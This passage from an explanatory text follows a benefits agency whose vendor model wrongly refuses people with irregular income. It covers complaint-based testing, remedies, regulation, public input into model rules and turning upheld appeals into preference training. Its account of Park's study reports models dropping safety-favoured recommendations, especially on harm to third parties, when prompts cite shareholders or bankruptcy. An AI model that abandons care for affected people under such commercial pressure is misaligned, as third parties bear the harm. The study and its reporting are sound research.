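The flag understates the problem. If *b* is 1, the flag means that people with irregular income are at least 1.5 times as likely as the average refused person to have been refused wrongly. The true figure is 7.3, because 58% of their refusals are wrong and the overall rate is 8%. Unfounded appeals from everyone else hide most of the difference. Dai and colleagues have a second formula that recovers the 58% exactly, but to use it the agency would need to know how often wrongly and rightly refused people in the group appeal. The random audit of 300 refusals could give only a rough estimate of those rates, since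 only two or three of the 24 people it found to be wrongly refused would have appealed.

The agency could instead count only upheld appeals. If the reviewers make no mistakes, 80 appeals are upheld, 70 of them from people with irregular income. The threshold is then about 30 or 34, depending on the test, and even the finite-sample test would flag the group after roughly ten upheld appeals.

This is much faster, but it relies on the reviewers. Suppose they share the model's bias against irregular incomes and uphold only 7 of the group's 70 justified appeals, but all 10 from everyone else. The group now has 7 of the 17 upheld appeals, the thresholds are about 10 and 12, and the test would take four to six months to flag the group. So the agency should run the test on all appeals as well as on upheld ones. If a group is overrepresented among all appeals but wins few of them, either its complaints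 are mostly unfounded or the reviewers are repeating the model's mistake, and someone should reread a sample of its files to find out which.

### People who don't complain

The test can't flag a group whose members don't appeal. If only 3% of wrongly refused people with irregular income appealed, and everyone else behaved as before, the group would file 31 of 215 appeals, or about 14%. That is below the 18% limit, so the test would probably never flag the group, however long it ran, even though the model still wrongly refused 700 of its members a month.

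Research on city complaint lines suggests that people often differ in how readily they report similar problems. *Equity in 311 Reporting* (2017) compared New York buildings in similar physical condition and found that residents' readiness to complain about heating and hot water varied with income, household type and command of English. *Scaling the Queue* (2026) describes later work on 9.6 million reports and a million inspection ratings, which found that richer neighbourhoods reported more.

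Under-reporting is hard to correct for because a problem that nobody reports leaves no record. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) addresses this by using duplicate reports. Once somebody has reported a fallen tree, the city knows it is there, and the rate of further reports shows how readily people in that neighbourhood report problems. If reports arrive independently and a fallen tree attracts an average of three before the city removes it, about 5% of such trees will go unreported. If the average is half a report, about 61% will. *Scaling the Queue* recommends making this correction before using complaint counts for anything else.

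The method doesn't transfer well to benefits decisions. Many people walk past the same tree and could report it, but a wrong refusal affects one person, and nobody else is likely to report it. The method might suit a public chatbot that gives thousands of users the same wrong answer, or a platform that leaves up a post many people have seen.

The better correction for the agency is to look at people who didn't complain. The audit of 300 refusals would include about 36 people with irregular income. About 21 of those refusals would be wrong, compared with about three among everyone else, which is a clearer pattern than a month of appeals provides. An audit is much weaker when the harm is rare. A random sample of 300 vaccinated people would very probably have contained no cases of myocarditis, while VAERS had 34 reports by late February.

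### Organised complaints and missing figures

The test assumes that complaints arrive independently, and a campaign breaks this assumption. A group that makes up 5% of those refused, and has no more errors than anyone else, would normally file about 13 of the 264 appeals. About 30 extra appeals from a single campaign would make the asymptotic test flag the group, and about 50 would make the finite-sample test flag it. Dai and colleagues mention *review bombing*, in which crowds flood a website with hostile reviews, as a sign of what a public reporting system might face.

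Organised complaints can be honest. A welfare-rights group that helps 50 seasonal workers to appeal may well have found a real fault. Discarding the appeals because they look alike would punish people for getting help, so it is better to review them and count the ones that are upheld. The agency should also count people instead of letters.

The base share can also be hard to determine. The agency can count how many refused claimants have irregular income, but an outside group usually can't. If the group guessed 6% when the true share was 12%, people with irregular income would seem over-represented by a factor of two even if they complained as often as everyone else. Even the vaccine researchers had to estimate some base shares, by multiplying the share of each age band by the share of each sex. Base shares can also change, for example when seasonal workers lose their jobs in autumn and apply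 at the same time. One way round the problem is to collect data from people whether or not they have a grievance. FairFare, a tool that Dai and colleagues describe, gathers pay data from ride-hailing drivers and can therefore calculate average pay.

The test also finds only groups that someone thought to record. Suppose the agency's files show whether a claimant has a permanent job but not whether her income is irregular, and 3,000 of the 10,000 people refused have no permanent job, including all 1,200 with irregular income. If the other 1,800 appeal at the same rate as everyone else, the whole category files about 118 of the 264 appeals. That is just under 45%, or just under 1.5 times the category's 30% share of refusals. The test would probably miss the fault, because the category also includes many people the model mostly judges correctly.

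Groups don't have to be demographic. Dai and colleagues suggest testing medicines by production batch, and the agency could similarly group appeals by document type, scanning office or model version. But the agency still has to think of the attribute beforehand. If the model makes mistakes whenever a bank statement runs to a second page, the agency is unlikely to have a field that records the number of pages.

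### Patterns in what people write

The text of complaints may reveal a fault that isn't recorded in any data field. The usual method is to convert each complaint into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings, and then group similar texts into clusters. A person or a language model then reads each cluster and names it.

Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, tried this on comments about software that listens to medical appointments and writes the notes. Across 50,123 appointments, 470 physicians at a large American hospital system left 467 comments. The researchers removed 77 that had nothing to do with safety and clustered the rest. The largest cluster, with 72 comments, concerned wrong medication names, doses and instructions. The filtering mattered because the first attempt at clustering had left 148 comments unsorted,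 many of them about safety.

The second-largest cluster concerned sleep medicine and seems to have come from one specialist who commented often. The software might be bad at sleep medicine, or this physician might just be conscientious. Of the 470 physicians, 415 left no comments, and one left 151. Some of those who left none may have corrected errors in their notes without reporting them. The researchers treat their clusters as signs that problems exist, not as measures of how common they are.

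*LLM-Guided Lifecycle-Aware Clustering of Multi-Turn Customer Support Conversations* (2026) addresses the same problem within a single support chat. Its method extracts each concern and removes repeats, so a customer who explains a fault five times adds only one entry to the cluster. The method would still count the sleep specialist once for every appointment.

Duplicates also inflate collections of news reports. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) used a language model to search the AI Incident Database, which consists mostly of press stories, for cases of chatbots and self-harm. The model found 12 matches for 2025, but three individual cases remained after people removed duplicates and stories that combined several cases. The framework treats such counts as a lower bound because most harm never reaches the press.

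Social media gives far more text. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, analysed 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. They used a sparse autoencoder, an algorithm that learns a limited set of recurring themes and describes each post by a few of them. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, or feeling attached to it, began to rise soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. To find out when someone could have noticed, the researchers ran a sequential test on the therapy theme, comparing how often it appeared with how often it had appeared before. The earliest alert came on 29 October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the issue.

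Hindsight helped here too, because the researchers already knew what had happened when they chose the therapy theme. A theme about gratitude towards ChatGPT would have set off an alert at about the same time, but probably nobody would have thought it important. The themes the algorithm learned from the forum's first 16 weeks never produced an alert for therapy, because they fit later posts about it too poorly. Many of the posts also praised ChatGPT, so the alert showed that its use was changing, not that anyone had been harmed.

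Comparing a theme with its own past doesn't require a base share, which nobody outside OpenAI could calculate. But it detects only change, so if the benefits model has misjudged irregular incomes since its first day, complaints about it will be steady and the test will miss the fault.

The two approaches work better together. Suppose the agency clusters its appeal letters and finds a cluster that mentions invoices, contracts and quiet months. It can use claimants' monthly earnings to count the refused people with irregular income, and add them as a 21st group. It should then test the group on next month's appeals, because it chose the group for being prominent in this month's. Adding the group barely changes the asymptotic threshold, which is still about 76 for 264 new appeals.

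## Deciding what to change and who must change it

The benefits agency now knows that its model makes mistakes when people have irregular incomes. Possible remedies range from paying one freelancer to switching the model off, but the agency can't carry out all of them because the vendor owns the model.

### Seven remedies

| Remedy | Speed | Cost | Can it be undone? | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
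| Reverse the case | Hours to weeks | A reviewer's time for each case | Hard to undo once the person has spent the money | Deployer; a court |
| Correct the data | Minutes for one record, months for a bad source | Low for a record, high for a source | Yes, if someone kept the old data | Deployer, or whoever supplies the data |
| Change a threshold or instruction | Hours, plus testing | Low | Easily | Deployer |
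| Block an output | Hours to days | Low to set up, but people must handle what the model no longer does | Easily | Deployer for its own service, developer for everyone |
| Amend the behaviour specification | Days to write, but no effect until training or instructions carry it | Low to write | Easily on paper | Developer |
| Retrain the model | Weeks to months | High, mostly for data and testing | Yes, if the developer kept the old version | Developer, or a deployer that holds a copy of the model |
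| Withdraw the system | Hours | Very high if nothing can replace it | Yes | Either; a regulator can order it |

The speeds and costs are rough estimates. The remedies are ordered by how many cases they can affect, not by how good they are. Withdrawal, for example, affects every case, including those the model gets right.

This month, 700 people with irregular income were wrongly refused, and reversing decisions on appeal would get payments to at most 70 of them. Correcting the data could help all 700, but only if the data caused the errors. If the agency's form has one box for monthly income, the data won't show that a good month was unusual, and the agency could ask for twelve months of earnings instead. A new form won't help if the model already has twelve months of figures and processes them wrongly.

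Changing a threshold is an imprecise way to correct an error. Suppose the model estimates the probability that a claimant is entitled, and the agency refuses anyone below 50%. Lowering the limit to 30% would approve some freelancers who were wrongly refused, but it would also pay people with steady incomes who aren't entitled. An instruction to average varying earnings over twelve months and accept bank statements as proof would target the freelancers' cases much more precisely. The agency could write it in an afternoon and rerun last month's 1,200 refusals to see which decisions change.

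To block the faulty output, the agency would stop the model from refusing anyone with irregular income and give those claims to caseworkers, who would spend about 400 hours a month on them. This works even if nobody knows why the model makes the mistake.

The vendor's behaviour specification probably doesn't mention freelancers. But the vendor could add a sentence telling the model to refer a file it can't classify instead of refusing it. Once the model had been trained to follow that instruction, the change could help claimants at every agency that uses it. Retraining is slower because it affects all of those agencies. Another agency's rules might count only last month's income, so the vendor would have to check that the correction for one customer hadn't created errors for the other. If the agency withdrew the system altogether, caseworkers would have to decide every claim, and people who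 are now paid within days might wait for weeks.

Because the agency doesn't know the cause yet, it should start with changes that are quick to make and easy to undo. It could stop the automatic refusals today, test the new instruction over the next week and report the fault to the vendor in the meantime. Caseworkers would keep handling these claims until the new instruction passed its tests.

All of these changes except reversal apply only to future decisions. If the fault has caused errors at the same rate for a year, it has produced about 8,400 wrong refusals, and most of the people affected never appealed. To correct these refusals, the agency would have to search its files and reopen the claims. This may well cost more than the technical repair, because the agency would have to pay a year of arrears, so it has a motive to announce that it has fixed the model and leave the past claims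 closed.

### What a deployer can get from someone else's model

Most deployers pay for access to a model that runs on the developer's computers. They can write instructions, choose which documents the model sees and decide what to do with its output, but they can't retrain it. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) tries to measure how much control this leaves them. The title refers to the range of recommendations a model can realistically produce after its developer has trained it towards values such as safety and honesty.

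Park, who works at the Bank for International Settlements, wrote 20 business dilemmas with two options each. In one, tests at a food factory show contamination that is below the legal limit but rising. The company can keep producing and monitor the levels, or halt production and look for the source. The model vendor's training should favour halting. Park gave each dilemma to four models, first neutrally and then with a sentence or two of pressure towards the other option, citing a duty to shareholders, looming bankruptcy or a threat from competitors. Each model answered 50 times under each condition. A "reversal" means that a model chose the vendor-favoured option at least half the time under neutral wording but less than half the time under pressure.

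| Model | Dilemmas where it favoured the vendor's option by default | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before instruction and alignment training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after that training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

The two commercial models never reversed on physical safety or honesty. They differed most on harm to third parties, where GPT-5 mini reversed in 78% of the tests and Claude Haiku in 11%.

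Park also calculates how far a deployer has to move a model to reverse its choice. If the model chooses the vendor's option with probability *p* by default, the distance to an even split is ½ ln(1 / (4*p*(1 − *p*))). This is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, in units called nats. The distance is 0.51 when *p* is 90%, 1.61 at 99% and 2.76 at 99.9%, so a model that almost always gives the same answer should be much harder to shift than one that usually does. The trained Llama model fits this prediction. Its choice reversed in two of the four dilemmas with a distance below 0.3, and in none of the nine with a distance above 1. The formula is only a warning sign, though, because there were few dilemmas and a deployer can't observe how far its own instructions can move the model.

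In a second experiment, the two Llama models ranked five groups with a stake in a company's decision. Before the training, the model put shareholders first in 69% of its rankings and customers first in 8%. Afterwards, it put shareholders first in 28% and customers first in 42%. The rankings were about as lopsided as before, so the training had replaced one set of priorities with another. A company that adopts such a model takes on these priorities, possibly without ever noticing.

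The reversal rates have limits as evidence. The untrained Llama model picked the two options about equally often overall, and a model that answers nearly at random will easily change which option it picks more often, so some of its apparent flexibility may be noise. Park deliberately kept the prompts simple, whereas a real deployer could supply detailed rules and evidence. Not reversing can also be desirable, since most people would be glad that a model keeps recommending a halt to contaminated production when someone mentions shareholders.

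The benefits agency is in a better position than Park's companies because paying people the money they are entitled to doesn't conflict with any vendor's values, so its instruction has a fair chance of working. In Park's harder case, a law requires an organisation to ration scarce medical resources by clinical criteria, and the model resists because it has learned to avoid anything resembling discrimination. If no instruction works, the organisation can accept the model's limits, switch to another vendor or take AI out of the decision. The gap between the two commercial models suggests that switching can make a real difference.

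Park recommends testing a model's behaviour before buying it and again after every update. The agency could use this method on 20 old claims whose correct outcomes it knows, running each claim 50 times with the new instruction and 50 times without it.

A deployer that runs an open-weight model, such as Llama, on its own computers can retrain the model itself. But under Article 25 of the AI Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the developer's legal duties.

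### Getting a fault to the developer

If an instruction doesn't solve the problem, the agency has to persuade the vendor to act, and its influence is greatest before it signs the contract. It could ask for notice of updates, continued access to the old version while it tests the new one, and a deadline for answering fault reports. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, point to procurement guidelines that encourage governments to use their buying power in this way and to monitor whether vendors keep their promises. A small charity buying the same model on standard terms can't negotiate for these protections. The freelancer ordinarily can't enforce a contract between the agency and the vendor. Cohen and Suzor suggest letting public interest groups enforce such contracts, or ask a court to declare what the contracts require. This would help most where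 the agency would rather not complain, perhaps because it chose the vendor.

The AI Act will add a legal channel for reporting the worst cases. Article 73 requires developers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. Serious incidents include death, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The developer must normally report within 15 days of learning of the incident, within 10 if someone has died, and within two for some widespread or infrastructure incidents. It must also investigate and take corrective action. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must tell the developer immediately, and then the authority. Like the right to an explanation in Article 86, Article 73 will probably have little effect before December 2027.

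It isn't clear that 700 wrong refusals would count as a serious incident under Article 73. They might if a claimant became seriously ill because she couldn't pay for medicine, or if the errors amounted to unlawful discrimination. Otherwise Article 73 wouldn't cover them, because they do moderate harm to many people and there is no single event to report. The agency would then have to rely on its ordinary duty to pass on what it learns from monitoring the system.

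Outside researchers sometimes find faults that neither company has noticed. In software security, researchers have long reported flaws privately, given the company time to repair them and then published. This custom is harder to apply to AI models. A security flaw can often be patched, but a model that tends to misread irregular incomes may need retraining. If other companies' models have the same fault, the researcher has to contact those companies too. Testing can also break a company's terms of use, and a researcher who fears losing her account or being sued may keep quiet. A developer that wants these reports should promise in advance not to punish good-faith testing, and should accept reports of harmful behaviour as well as security flaws.

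### Blocking a false statement or correcting the model

OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT and offers ChatGPT to the public, so anyone with a complaint knows whom to ask. Even so, two complaints about false statements about people have led to a long argument over the remedy.

A Norwegian man asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his three sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year sentence. The story was false, but it gave his real home town and the right number of sons. He wrote to OpenAI and got a template reply. In March 2025, noyb (2025), a privacy organisation in Vienna, complained on his behalf to Norway's data protection authority. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model (train it further) so that it gives accurate results about him, and suggested a fine.

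The earlier complaint, from April 2024, was about a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to AI News, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date. It could block answers to prompts containing his name, but that would have blocked all other information about him.

By 2026, OpenAI had more precise tools. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder*, which summarises an investigation by four Canadian regulators, reports that the company can now block specific personal details about a public figure while leaving the rest available. It handles correction requests through web search: the model looks up current information about the person and uses it in its answer. OpenAI has also retired the early models that the regulators investigated, and it masks names and other personal details in the training data for new ones.

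TRT World's *ChatGPT cooks up 'horror story', faces complaint* reports that, according to noyb, ChatGPT stopped calling the Norwegian man a murderer once it could search the internet. But noyb also says the false information is still in the system. If so, the error could return whenever the model answers without searching.

Whether anything false "remains" depends on what the model contains. Jansen explains in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that the model generates such statements afresh rather than copying them from wrong training data. OpenAI may therefore have no stored sentence about a murder to delete, but the model may still tend to produce a plausible biography for a person it has little information about. Blocking hides the result of that tendency for one name. Fine-tuning the model on this man's life might remove the tendency for him, but the model could still invent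 a criminal record for the next unknown person, so noyb's main request would change the model but correct only one case. A system correction would train the model to say that it doesn't know who someone is.

The same distinction affects the legal claim, because the right to have a statement corrected applies only to personal data. Jansen suggests that an invented statement about a real person may or may not be personal data, depending on whether it appears factual or fictional. A fluent account of a trial and a sentence appears factual.

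Nobody has ruled on either complaint. In November 2026, noyb still listed the Norwegian case as pending, now with Ireland's Data Protection Commission. *Artificial Intelligence*, noyb's list of its cases, showed the 2024 complaint as pending in late October 2026, about two and a half years after noyb filed it. Models don't stay in service that long, so OpenAI might already have replaced "the model" by the time it is ordered to fine-tune it. A useful order would therefore have to cover the model's successors.

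Formal penalties haven't fared well either. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* reports that the Court of Rome annulled Italy's €15 million fine on OpenAI in March 2026. But the Forum also argues that earlier pressure from regulators led OpenAI to add a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and an age check within weeks. These were changes to the service around the model, which a company can make much faster than it can retrain the model.

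### Turning decided cases into rules

A regulator's order, or the agency's decision to pay the freelancer, settles one dispute. Before it can guide later ones, someone has to work out what general rule it supports. The rule "pay this claimant" is too narrow to help anyone else, and "accept bank statements" is too broad, because a statement full of unexplained cash deposits proves very little.

Courts deal with this through precedent. A judge gives reasons, and later judges ask whether a new case resembles the old one in the ways that mattered. A *case repository* applies this idea to AI. Its builders collect real cases, ask specialists which features should affect the outcome, and vary those features to create new cases near the boundary. People then judge the new cases, and their judgments become examples of acceptable behaviour.

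For the agency, the freelancer's claim would be the first entry. Specialists might say that the length of her records and the source of the deposits matter, but her profession doesn't. They could write a version with only four months of records, another in which half the income is unexplained cash, and a third in which her average is below the limit but her last three months are far above it. Reviewers who agree that the agency should pay the original claimant may well disagree about these. Their disagreement shows where the written rule is unclear, so the agency can settle those points before the model decides many such claims.

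The agency can use the repository without the vendor's help by giving the model the most similar decided cases with each new claim. The vendor could use the same cases to train the model or to draft a sentence in its specification. Written reasons matter in both uses because a model given only "paid" and "refused" may pick up the wrong similarity and treat photographers as eligible and decorators as ineligible.

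Precedents can also spread mistakes, because a repository built from biased reviews will make the bias look like settled policy. The agency therefore needs a way to overrule old decisions, and it should add cases from its random audit to the repository as well as cases from appeals.

### Public input into behaviour specifications

Disputes over a general assistant's rules are often about values, which no benefits law settles. Developers have experimented with asking the public. Cohen and Suzor recount that in 2023 Anthropic recruited 1,000 people in the United States to propose and vote on rules for the "constitution" that specifies how its model Claude should behave. The company trained a test model on the public's version but didn't adopt that version as a whole for its products. In 2024 it added a principle on respect for disability rights and credited the exercise.

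OpenAI tried another method in 2025. It asked roughly 1,000 people from several countries to rank possible answers to contentious prompts, then compared their preferences with its Model Spec. It found broad agreement between the two and amended the Spec to resolve some of the differences. It declined two changes that many participants favoured. One would have allowed more political content tailored to particular audiences, which OpenAI thought too risky. The other concerned sexual content for adults, which it said needed more work.

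These exercises changed the specifications a little. But the participants were not people with upheld complaints, and they mostly answered questions the company had set. Cohen and Suzor warn that companies can keep contentious matters off the agenda, intentionally or not, and that they reserve the right to judge which recommendations are feasible. Choosing participants is also difficult. A thousand Americans can't represent users in India, and the affected public keeps changing as people find new uses for a model.

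Another weakness of voting, which Cohen and Suzor point out, is that a majority may fail to recognise a threat that mainly affects a marginalised group. If 5% of the public had irregular incomes, a representative sample of 1,000 would include about 50 such people. Their votes would hardly affect the result, however badly the system treated them. But one person with good evidence can win an appeal even if the majority disagrees.

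### Who should have the last word

Critics tend to underestimate the case for leaving these decisions to the developer. The developer knows the model best, can act within hours and may be liable if a change causes harm. OpenAI's refusal to loosen its rules on political content shows the advantage of letting the developer decide. Survey participants don't have to deal with the consequences if a campaign uses the model to manipulate voters, and a company that adopted every popular proposal would sometimes make its model more dangerous.

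But the same discretion lets a company reject a change because it would be expensive. Abiri accepts that written rules, appeals and outside review make private power less arbitrary. His example is Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that gives reasons for its content decisions and aims to set precedents. He argues that such procedures can justify how a company applies its rules but not its authority to make them. He would therefore place the rulebooks under binding public law and give affected people a way to challenge and shape them.

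Independent boards offer a middle course, though their record is poor. Cohen and Suzor describe how Google dismantled its AI ethics board after employees objected to some of the members, and how Twitter dissolved its Trust and Safety Council after the company was sold. Much of the ethics board at Axon, which makes police equipment, resigned when the company failed to consult it on plans for drones armed with tasers. OpenAI's non-profit board had the power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in 2023, but pressure from staff and investors brought him back. Cohen and Suzor also criticise that board for failing to give clear and persuasive reasons at the time.

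They conclude that a single guardian isn't enough and that many partly independent bodies should check one another. Inside a company, these might include auditors and safety staff protected from arbitrary dismissal. Outside it, public interest groups would need the means to organise, access to independent information and formal ways to challenge the rules as well as individual outputs. The aim is to keep decisions about the public interest open to revision, since people will keep disagreeing about what it requires.

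Public contest takes time, and the groups with the most money and practice tend to get the most attention. Cohen and Suzor cite research on two online participation projects, in Madrid and Taiwan, where well-connected citizens learned to exploit the rules. They reply that people will coordinate under any system, and that open procedures at least make that coordination visible. This is persuasive for slow questions, such as how an assistant should discuss a disputed political issue, but less so when a model is giving dangerous medical advice that the developer could block within hours.

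The developer should be free to block first in such a case, provided that it publishes its reasons and an outside body can reopen the decision. The freelancer's case needs a different arrangement because the legislature has already decided who is entitled to the benefit. Neither the vendor's values nor a survey of its users should affect whether irregular income counts. The agency must apply the law, a court can correct the agency's interpretation, and the vendor must supply a model that follows the law.

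## Turning upheld complaints into training

If the benefits agency's new instruction doesn't stop the errors, the vendor may have to retrain the model. The agency can send the vendor the case files in which reviewers overturned a refusal, but someone must first convert each file into a form the model can train on, such as an input with a good answer. A careless conversion can teach the model something no reviewer decided.

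### What a reviewed complaint adds

Most preference data contain little information per item. For example, *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers align their models, describes a 2022 Anthropic paper in which crowdworkers compared pairs of answers. Such comparisons show which answers people preferred, but not why. The researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight.

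Users can provide similar data by clicking on whichever of two answers they prefer. *Users as Annotators* (2025) warns that this feedback lacks quality control and proposes a way to estimate how attentive each user was. That should help with random clicking, but an attentive user can still prefer a wrong answer.

An upheld complaint adds a reason, a verdict and an affected person. The reason shows which part of the refusal was wrong, so the model is less likely to learn from an irrelevant similarity between cases. The affected person knows facts that nobody else does, such as which month's earnings were unusual, and has a strong motive to prove them.

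The verdict matters because people often can't see whether an output was right. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small customer-service models on conversations in which simulated customers seemed satisfied. The customers couldn't see whether the model had done what they asked, and in 80% of these conversations they thanked it even though it had failed. Similarly, a benefits claimant knows that the agency refused her but may not know whether the law supports the refusal.

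*How to gain control and influence algorithms* (Kuilman, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2024) gives a more philosophical argument for learning from contestation. Designers have to decide in advance which facts and values are relevant, but they can't foresee everything that will matter. The paper illustrates this with a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A robot has to rescue its battery from a room containing a bomb. It pulls out the wagon holding the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The designers then build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions, and it is still deducing irrelevant ones when the bomb explodes.

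Kuilman and colleagues conclude that designers should expect to miss relevant moral reasons and should let people who use or are affected by the system point them out. They distinguish three places where a designer then has to look for the fault: the *context* (the data and circumstances the system takes into account), the *telos* (the goal it optimises) and *saliency* (which patterns it can pick up). Any or all of these could make a hiring system sexist.

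The freelancer's complaint could likewise have any of three causes. The agency's form may have no room for twelve months of earnings, which is a fault in the context. The vendor may have trained the model to imitate past caseworkers rather than apply the law, which is a fault in its goal. Or the model may have all the figures but give too much weight to the latest month. Retraining on corrected cases could help only with the last two. Kuilman and colleagues want a designer to make this diagnosis because an automated process could overlook what matters, just as the original system did.

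Their argument is conceptual and includes no data, so it doesn't show how often complaints reveal something that testing or expert advice would have missed. It also applies more directly to an assistant than to benefits decisions, where the law determines what is relevant.

### From a case file to training material

The parts of the freelancer's file useful for training are the input, the contested output, the corrected output and the reason for the correction. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways of training on feedback given in words. Some methods train on the whole critique together with the input and the revised answer, while others reduce the judgment to a preference between two answers. The four conversions below also differ in what they leave out.

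| Form | The freelancer's version | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Training example | Her complete file, followed by a decision to pay that averages her earnings over twelve months | The mistake the model made |
| Preference pair | The same file, with the decision to pay marked as better than the refusal | The reviewer's reason, except where the better decision states it |
| Rule for an AI grader | "A decision on varying earnings must average them over twelve months" | The details of her case |
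| Test case | The same file and the expected result, kept out of training | Nothing, but the model doesn't learn from it |

A grader is a second model that scores the first model's outputs against written rules, and training uses the scores as a reward signal. The grader can apply one rule to thousands of new decisions, including decisions about people who never complained. It may share the first model's fault, so the vendor should test it on the contested refusals before using it in training.

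The vendor has to choose the training input carefully, because the freelancer sent her bank statements with her appeal and the model didn't have them when it refused her. If the vendor pairs her original file with the decision to pay, it teaches the model to pay people who haven't shown what they earn. The model should learn to request bank statements when it gets the original file, and to pay only when it gets the completed one. So the complaint record has to show whether the model misread the evidence or the claimant sent something new.

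Someone also has to write the corrected output. Training requires an example of a whole decision, with the calculation and the rule behind it, not just the result "overturned". A language model can draft this example from the reviewer's notes, but the reviewer should check it, because the model being trained will be trained to imitate any mistakes in it. Since the files contain bank records, the agency should confirm that it is allowed to send them to the vendor, and remove names and account numbers before it does.

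### The preference loss

To train on preference pairs, a developer needs a formula that turns "this answer is better" into a number that training can reduce. The usual starting point is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each answer a score and derives from the scores how likely one answer is to win a comparison:

P(*y*⁺ beats *y*⁻) = σ( *r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻) )

Here *x* is the input, *y*⁺ is the better answer, *y*⁻ is the worse one and *r* is the score. The function σ (sigma), defined as σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)), turns any number into a probability. If the two scores are equal, the better answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. If the better answer scores 2 points higher, the chance is 88%. A developer can fit a reward model to many pairs in this way.

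*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) does without the separate reward model. It uses the language model's own probabilities in place of the scores:

loss = −log σ( β · [ log( π(*y*⁺|*x*) / π_ref(*y*⁺|*x*) ) − log( π(*y*⁻|*x*) / π_ref(*y*⁻|*x*) ) ] )

- π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model in training gives answer *y* to input *x*.
- π_ref(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the *reference model* gives the same answer. The reference is usually a frozen copy from before this training.
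- The first logarithm is positive if training has made the better answer more likely than it was, and negative if it has made it less likely.
- The second logarithm measures the same change for the worse answer. Subtracting it rewards the model for making that answer less likely.
- β (beta) controls how far the model moves from the reference. With a larger β, a small change already brings the loss down, so training has less to gain from a bigger one.
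- The minus sign and the outer logarithm turn a high probability of preferring the better answer into a low loss.

At the start, the model and the reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log(0.5), or 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the decision to pay the freelancer and halves that of the refusal. The bracket is then log 2 + log 2, about 1.39. With β at 0.1, the value Kongsilp used, the loss falls only to 0.63, and training will keep raising the probability of paying relative to that of refusing. With β at 1, the loss would already be 0.22.

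The formula depends only on the difference between the two changes, so the loss can fall even when the correct decision becomes less likely. For example, if the refusal became a hundred times less likely and the correct decision half as likely, the bracket would be about 3.9 and the loss would still fall. The model would have learned to avoid that refusal without learning to pay, and it might produce a third kind of output, such as a differently worded refusal. Also training the model on the corrected decision as an ordinary example reduces this risk.

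*Lean Finder* (2025) shows what such data can look like. It is a search tool for a library of formal mathematics, and its developers let users vote results up or down on a public website. They combined these votes with users' choices between two search tools and with judgments by GPT-4o to get 1,154 items, each containing a query, a better result and a worse one. They then trained the tool on these items with DPO.

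DPO doesn't always improve a model. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, tried it as a baseline on logs of simulated feedback. The logs didn't contain pairs of better and worse answers, so the researchers had to construct them. Both models they trained then scored slightly lower on a test, falling from 49.2 to 47.8 and from 49.8 to 48.4. When a complaint is upheld, a reviewer has approved the better answer, which may help, but Li and colleagues didn't test such pairs.

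### Fifty claims to train on and twenty to keep back

In the running example, reviewers uphold 70 appeals a month from people with irregular income. The vendor randomly picks 50 of them for training and sets aside the other 20 as test cases. It has to make this split before anyone writes variants. Otherwise a variant of a test case could end up in the training set, and the model might pass the test because it was trained on nearly the same claim.

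Fifty claims can't cover every kind of irregular income, so the vendor could write variants of them, as the builders of a case repository do. If it wrote four for each claim, two could change details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the documents, and keep the outcome. The other two could change something that does matter, such as the average income or the number of months on record. A language model can draft the 200 variants, but a reviewer has to decide each one, because the faulty model would repeat its fault. At five minutes each, the reviewer would need about 17 hours.

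The upheld complaints also have a bias that no reviewer can remove. People appeal against wrong refusals, but hardly anyone appeals against a payment they weren't entitled to. All 50 completed files therefore end in payment, and the model could get every one of them right by approving everyone with an irregular income. The 700 wrong refusals would disappear, but 500 people a month would start receiving money they weren't entitled to. Appeals from the group would stop, so the agency might think the training had worked perfectly.

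To prevent this, the training set needs claims with irregular income that the model was right to refuse. Only about 10 of these are appealed each month, and the random audit of 300 refusals would find about 15 more. The agency needs 70 so that it can again train on 50 and keep 20 back. To find the other 45, it has to review roughly 108 more refusals of claims with irregular income, which takes 36 hours at 20 minutes each. The review would also find about 63 more people who were wrongly refused and should be paid. In the preference pairs made from the correct refusals, the refusal is the better answer and payment the worse one.

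Li and colleagues have some evidence that it matters to include training examples where the right choice is to change nothing. Part of their system decides whether to refine an answer further, and it is normally trained on both answers that should be kept and answers that should be refined. When they removed the answers that should be kept, accuracy on an instruction-following test fell from 69.7% to 57.6%, probably because the system began to change answers that were already correct. Refusing a benefit is a different task, but approving every freelancer would be a similar mistake.

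| Material | Number | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Upheld complaints, with complete files | 50 | Pay |
| Original files of, say, 20 people who sent new evidence on appeal | 20 | Ask for the missing documents |
| Variants with irrelevant changes | 100 | Pay |
| Variants with relevant changes | 100 | Refuse, or ask for more records |
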